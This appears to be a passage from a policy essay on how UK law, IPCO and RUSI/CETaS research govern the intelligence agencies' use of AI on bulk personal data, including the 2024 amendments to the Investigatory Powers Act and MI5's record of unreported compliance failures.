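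The agencies complained that getting a new warrant for bulk personal data took too long, with a median time of over three months at MI5, even though some of the datasets were public and companies could use them freely. The delays held up the training of AI models and made it harder to work with outside partners. The agencies proposed a lighter regime for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, such as news articles, podcasts and company registers. MI5 and MI6 estimated that about 20% of their bulk personal datasets would qualify, and GCHQ about 8%. Lord Anderson supported the proposal on condition that a judicial commissioner approved the classification. He called the loosening "relatively minor", but noted that the share of qualifying datasets could grow once authorisation became easier.

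Parliament adopted the lighter regime in the Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024, which added Part 7A to the IPA. It came into force in October 2024. In its explanatory notes to the Act, the government justifies the change by arguing that the old safeguards went beyond what the European Convention requires for such data. The Home Office says the Act will help the agencies to "rapidly draw insights from vast quantities of data".

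Under Part 7A, the agency itself decides whether keeping and examining a dataset is necessary and proportionate. The judicial commissioner reviews only whether the dataset meets the low-privacy test. Once a commissioner has approved a category of datasets, the agency needs no further approval to add others that fit it. The test lists factors such as the nature of the data, whether people made it public themselves and how widely known it is. The list does not include the analysis the agency plans to run, although the agency must consider "all the circumstances".

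The low-privacy test fits badly with the argument that intrusion depends on analysis. Thousands of local news reports may each be harmless, but AI could combine them into a detailed profile of a campaigner, and an agency can add intercepted material. The test concerns the articles, and a commissioner might never review the profile.

Some provisions of Part 7A help. An agency may define a category by the use it will make of the data, which could tie an approval to, say, training translation software. Authorisations normally last 12 months, and the agency must cancel one if it considers the conduct no longer proportionate. If it finds during examination that part of a dataset no longer meets the low-privacy test, it must stop work on that part as far as is reasonably practicable. However, a new analytical tool does not automatically trigger these duties to reconsider, and the agency itself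 judges proportionality throughout.

The record of reviews under the older rules is mixed. Lord Anderson learned that no minister or judicial commissioner had ever refused to renew a warrant for bulk personal data. This may mean that the agencies sought renewal only when they had a good case, or that the renewal process was not very rigorous. However, GCHQ had cancelled 11 such warrants early, five of them because the data was less valuable than expected.

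The civil liberties groups Liberty and Privacy International, by contrast, told Lord Anderson that even the old safeguards were inadequate. Privacy International later objected, in *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice*, that the draft codes under the 2024 Act left too much room for arbitrary decisions and risked continued breaches of the right to privacy.

The 2024 Act therefore does not address the argument Babuta and his co-authors made in 2020. For the data it covers, it reduces outside scrutiny of proportionality and leaves reassessment to the agencies. Lord Anderson expected that a complete replacement for the IPA would have to be contemplated before the end of the decade, and he listed the shift from acquisition to use among the points to consider when Parliament next changes the law.

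## Guidance, testing and independent scrutiny

UK law largely leaves the agencies to judge whether a new kind of analysis is proportionate, so the guidance their staff follow and who checks their work matter a great deal. Babuta's views on both go back to his 2019 commentary, in which he demanded that the agencies adopt AI and keep the public's consent while doing so.

### Innovation and consent

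Babuta called the first demand an "obligation to innovate". He argued in the RUSI commentary that the agencies have a legal and social duty to protect the public, so people might see reluctance to adopt better methods as a failure to do their job. Killworth of GCHQ said more bluntly that "either we adapt to start using new techniques, or we become irrelevant".

"Obligation" is a strong word for this argument. A duty to protect people gives an agency a reason to use tools that work, and Babuta himself later rejected the idea of using AI to predict who will become a terrorist.

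The second demand is partly practical. Killworth said GCHQ had learned from Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about its surveillance that it must discuss new technology with wider society. Without that discussion, people would not trust the agencies, which would then eventually lose their legal powers. Babuta agreed but saw that secrecy would make it hard to reassure people. He also thought some groups would oppose all surveillance policy "by default". That is a little unfair to critics such as Liberty, whose court cases have often concerned specific safeguards and have sometimes succeeded.

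If the public cannot see how an agency uses AI, public consent has to depend on confidence in the rules and the people who enforce them.

### Guidance written for the agencies

By April 2020, there was plenty of general advice on AI. Babuta and colleagues list 19 examples in an annex, from governments, international bodies and companies such as Google and Microsoft, but they thought most of it didn't tell staff what to do in practice. An analyst who reads that AI should be fair and accountable still doesn't know whether to run a particular model on a particular dataset. Unclear limits can also make staff too cautious to try a new method that would give better results.

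The authors want guidance specific to national security, with standard steps for weighing a tool's risks and benefits throughout its use. They suggest starting from Algocare, which turns principles of public law and human rights into practical points for police forces to consider.

They want this guidance to operate within the existing oversight regime, because "excessive layers of oversight" could stifle innovation and leave the agencies unable to adapt. Lord Anderson's 2023 review gave this worry some support, because the agencies told him that slow warrants were delaying the training of AI models. But they were complaining about one approval process, which doesn't show that any further check would be excessive.

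Under their proposals, an agency would assess the implications for privacy and human rights at the start of each AI project and decide how much oversight the project needs. It would test the tool in live conditions and keep reviewing it. Senior staff would remain accountable, so developers would have to explain error rates in terms that managers without technical training can understand. IPCO would continue to approve warrants and inspect agencies, but with more technical expertise. It could bring in outside experts to discuss difficult questions in confidence.

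The first step is the weak point because an agency that wants a tool has an interest in concluding that the tool needs little oversight. The authors do not say who would correct that conclusion.

The authors recognise that guidance cannot settle every case. Individual analysts will still have to make ethical judgements, and where the rules are unclear they may bear responsibility that belongs to the organisation. They want a culture in which staff can raise doubts openly. They also quote the intelligence scholar Jamie Gaskarth, who thinks robust challenge depends on people from varied backgrounds questioning everyday practice.

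### What MI5 did not report

Babuta and colleagues use MI5's handling of personal data to show why oversight needs proper resources. In June 2019, IPCO reprimanded MI5 for "unlawful" handling and said it would need more convincing than usual that the agency's arrangements were fit for purpose. In October, after a series of inspections, IPCO said MI5 had devoted substantial resources to the problem and praised the speed and focus of its response. On this account, oversight worked, though late, because IPCO's criticism led MI5 to put things right.

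In a case decided in January 2023, Liberty and Privacy International took MI5 to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal over computer systems in which MI5 stored and analysed data it had obtained under warrant. The law required MI5 to review this data and delete what it no longer needed, and MI5 admitted that it had failed to do so between 2016 and 2019.

The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's judgment in *(1) Liberty, (2) Privacy International* (2023) also records that MI5 was aware of possible failures in late 2015 and knew from May 2016 of a very high risk that it was breaking the law. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads IPCO, received no notice of these problems until 21 February 2019. Since 2018, a code of practice has required agencies to report such an error within ten working days of establishing that it occurred.

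The tribunal found "very serious failings" going back to 2014, according to the New Law Journal's *Spies under fire for secret surveillance* (2023). It also found that successive home secretaries had ignored signs of the breaches and unlawfully continued to approve MI5's warrants. Liberty adds in *Landmark Snoopers' Charter ruling exposes years of rule-breaking by MI5* (2023) that MI5 had breached its duty of candour to the tribunal in an earlier case.

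The claimants won only part of their case. Euronews (2023) reported that the tribunal dismissed their wider challenge to the safeguards in the IPA and its predecessor, and refused to quash any warrants or order MI5 to delete data. Suella Braverman, then home secretary, called the failings "historic" and stressed that MI5 had kept only a small part of the material for too long.

IPCO lacked information, not the expertise to understand the technology, and AI was not the cause of the problem. The warrant system also relied on MI5's assurance, required in each application, that it would handle the material properly and keep it no longer than necessary. A minister or judge could not tell from the application whether that assurance was true.

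Technical expertise did help once IPCO knew where to look. According to Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers*, inspectors spent 48 days at MI5 between March and September 2019, with help from IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel. The 2020 paper does not really address the greater difficulty of how IPCO finds out about a problem that an agency has not reported. AI makes this more serious, since an agency could run a new tool on data that it should already have deleted.

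### Firmer proposals for the police

Two months before the GCHQ paper, Babuta and Oswald published *Data Analytics and Algorithms in Policing in England and Wales* with RUSI. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation commissioned it for a review of bias in algorithms. The study drew on 69 participants from policing, government, universities, regulators and civil society. It covered software that police use to gain insights, guide operations or make predictions, but left out facial recognition and covert surveillance.

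Participants were widely concerned that police had no official national guidance on algorithms. Forces also often lacked a clear business case for the software, according to Computer Weekly's *Police algorithms need national guidance 'as a matter of urgency'*. Every officer the researchers interviewed named austerity as the main reason for developing new data tools. Some forces chose a purpose for their data analysis only after seeing the results. This is hard to reconcile with necessity, because a force cannot show that an analysis is needed for a purpose it has not yet chosen.

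Police Professional's *'Ethical oversight needed' for police data analytics* reported that Babuta and Oswald could not say whether American findings of racial bias in police algorithms also applied in the UK. They still wanted forces to look for discrimination at every stage of a project.

Their proposals for the police are more specific than those for the agencies:

| | Police, February 2020 | Intelligence agencies, April 2020 |
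|---|---|---|
| Assessment at the start | An "integrated impact assessment" that includes an independent ethical assessment | An internal assessment of privacy, human rights and the oversight needed |
| Accountability | A named senior owner for each project | Senior staff who understand the tool's limits |
| Record of tools in use | A national catalogue of algorithms that inform operational decisions | No equivalent |
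| Outside scrutiny | Ethics committees, local or national | IPCO, with outside experts meeting in confidence |

The authors also wanted suppliers of police software to allow a full audit, even where they claimed intellectual property rights. In an earlier paper, Oswald and Babuta had proposed that the police inspectorate check whether forces follow new guidance on machine learning, according to Police Professional's *Police machine learning may have 'unintended consequences that are difficult to anticipate'*.

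Some of the difference arises because the agencies already had a specialist overseer, IPCO, whereas police forces received ethical advice from various groups with no clear division of responsibilities. An intelligence agency also cannot publish a list of its tools, but it could give IPCO a classified one. Inspectors would then know which systems to ask about, and an agency would be less likely to leave one out by accident. People with security clearance could likewise carry out an independent ethical assessment.

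### Testing and accreditation

In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, his April 2024 report with Megan Hughes and others, Babuta returned to the question of whether AI tools work. Hughes and colleagues held interviews and focus groups with 30 intelligence analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed how they would respond to a threat to election security. The evidence the officials considered included invented results from a machine learning classifier.

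Officials generally trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to work out why. They were more willing to rely on an AI finding if a conventional source supported it. Their technical knowledge varied greatly, and they wanted strong assurance before basing a decision on AI. The authors acknowledge that people may behave differently when they know researchers are watching, and the group of 16 was small, but the caution they found is plausible for decisions of this kind.

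The report also makes a better argument for the obligation to innovate than the one from 2019, because it relies on a written standard. The government's professional standards for intelligence assessment call for comprehensive coverage of the available information. The authors argue that analysts who choose not to use AI risk falling short of that standard, because they cannot get through the volume of data without it. This argument is about the quality of analysis, and an agency would still have to justify any intrusion separately.

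Hughes and colleagues recommend a formal accreditation programme to provide the assurance that officials wanted. Every model used in intelligence analysis would have to meet minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency, and come with a record of its known biases and what developers had done about them. Each organisation would then test whether a model suits a particular task, using a testing process that the programme had accredited. For example, a translation model that met the general requirements might still need a further test before analysts used it on a dialect it had rarely processed.

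The recommendation concerns reliability more than privacy. The authors left out the use of AI-based intelligence to justify investigations or warrant applications, where a mistake could seriously harm an individual. Reliability matters to proportionality, but a profiling tool could pass every accuracy test and be more intrusive because it is accurate. The technical experts running the tests would come from the intelligence community and the rest of government, so accreditation would not be outside scrutiny.

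### IPCO's approach to AI since 2025

In March 2025 IPCO published a statement of its "scope of interest" in AI. It mainly wants to know whether AI increases the number of people authorities can investigate, and how it changes intended and collateral intrusion. According to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), the tools covered include AI that helps staff apply for surveillance powers, analyses the data they obtain, or manages how long they keep it. Ordinary office software counts if it has relevant AI features.

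Inspectors now use this framework on their visits. This partly addresses Babuta's concern about analysis after collection, because inspectors can ask about a tool even if its use required no new warrant.

Sir Brian Leveson, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, chaired a CETaS panel on public attitudes that spring. Computer Weekly quoted him as saying, "AI could soon underpin the investigatory cycle." At the panel, he warned that AI could extend investigations to far more people, raising concerns about privacy, proportionality and collateral intrusion.

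The *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025) is the closest thing yet to the guidance they wanted. IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel produced it, building on the 2023 framework, which the panel's chair, Muffy Calder, helped to write. The aid sets out questions for four stages, from the first idea for a model to the use of its results. They include why the task needs AI when simple rules might do, and whether a model's results feed straight into a second model without a person checking them. The answer to the second question could reveal the kind of cumulative intrusion that the 2020 paper describes.

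Agencies do not have to use the aid. The panel wrote it for AI models in general and says it is neither IPCO policy nor the legal test of proportionality. IPCO also notes that the panel's advice cannot constrain a judicial commissioner's decision.

IPCO has limited means to follow any of this up. The government gave it £15.31 million for 2025/26, about 4% less than the year before. The three agencies had a combined budget of £4.5 billion in 2024/25, roughly £290 for every pound of IPCO's, and IPCO also oversees some 600 other public authorities, most of them far smaller. The panel has six members, each contracted for 20 days a year, although Calder says she works more than that. In the annual report, Leveson asks the government to remember that strong powers need strong oversight, and IPCO warns that further cuts could make inspections less frequent or less thorough. The 2020 paper argued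 that oversight should become better resourced as AI spread.

### Objections to this kind of oversight

Critics' main complaint is that the system trusts the agencies too much. Caroline Wilson Palow of Privacy International told Computer Weekly, with the MI5 case in mind, that "we must verify, not trust alone". Calder, by contrast, says the panel's relationships with the agencies rest on trust and that this makes the arrangement work well. The panel has a statutory power to demand documents but has never used it.

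That record may mean that the agencies hand over whatever the panel requests. But the panel can only request documents it suspects exist, and there have been further failures of candour since the 2023 ruling. In June 2025 the BBC reported that MI5 had given IPCO false information about its handling of a violent neo-Nazi agent, known as X, and that IPCO had softened a critical report as a result. IPCO said MI5 had "misled" it. The prime minister then directed Leveson to investigate how false evidence about the agent had reached the courts, and Leveson submitted the classified version of the findings in July 2026, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation*.

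IPCO can also be persistent. In 2023 the foreign secretary refused to show the Commissioner, Brian Leveson, certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority. Leveson challenged the decision and got the documents in September 2024.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because much of the panel's advice is too sensitive to publish and outsiders cannot tell how good it is or whether the commissioners follow it. Ian Brown, a consultant on internet regulation, suggests that panel members appear before Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, in private where necessary. Calder thinks this would achieve nothing and make the panel's work more bureaucratic. Brown's case is stronger, because the committee already handles secret material and the public has no other way to learn whether the panel makes a difference.

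To address the problem of secrecy, Babuta and colleagues proposed that IPCO consult outside experts in confidence. This has proved difficult. IPCO chose Eric Kind, the surveillance expert who had pointed out the gap between collection and review, as its head of investigations, but dropped the plan after MI5 objected. A court later found that the Home Office had unfairly refused him security clearance after MI5 complained about his work with privacy groups. More recently, IPCO has held private meetings with campaigners, one of whom told Computer Weekly that the meetings felt like "box-ticking". If experts who have worked with critics of the agencies cannot get clearance, confidential discussions will tend to include only people the agencies already find acceptable.

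There are also doubts about independence. GCHQ commissioned the 2020 paper and co-commissioned the 2024 report, and half the panel's members come from the defence industry or the intelligence services. According to the 2020 paper, changes made for security reasons did not affect its conclusions, and Calder says panel members are there for their expertise and represent nobody. A former GCHQ engineer may know better than an academic where to look for problems. But neither response would satisfy someone who thinks insiders tend to spend more time on how to use a tool responsibly than on whether to use it at all.

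The most far-reaching objection is that guidance cannot replace law. After the 2023 ruling, Liberty said the surveillance laws "are not fit for purpose". The European Union's AI legislation exempts national security, and Prabu and Wisniak (2026) call for clear limits on that exemption in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*. They cite Spain, where the government invoked national security when it refused to release the source code of a program that decides who gets help with electricity bills. The Spanish Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2025.

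Babuta and colleagues would probably reply that new legal restrictions could stop the agencies keeping up with their adversaries. The MI5 case gives them some support, since MI5 broke rules that were already law and might have broken another. Yet Liberty and Privacy International could win at the tribunal only because those rules were binding. An agency that ignored the panel's assessment aid would break no law by doing so, and the two groups would have no case.

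A modest change would legally require agencies to tell IPCO before they apply a new kind of analysis to bulk data. They would not need further approval, so this would largely avoid the delays feared in the 2020 paper. It would still depend on agencies' honesty, but an agency that kept quiet would be breaking the law, and inspectors could compare what they found with a list of the tools agencies had reported.
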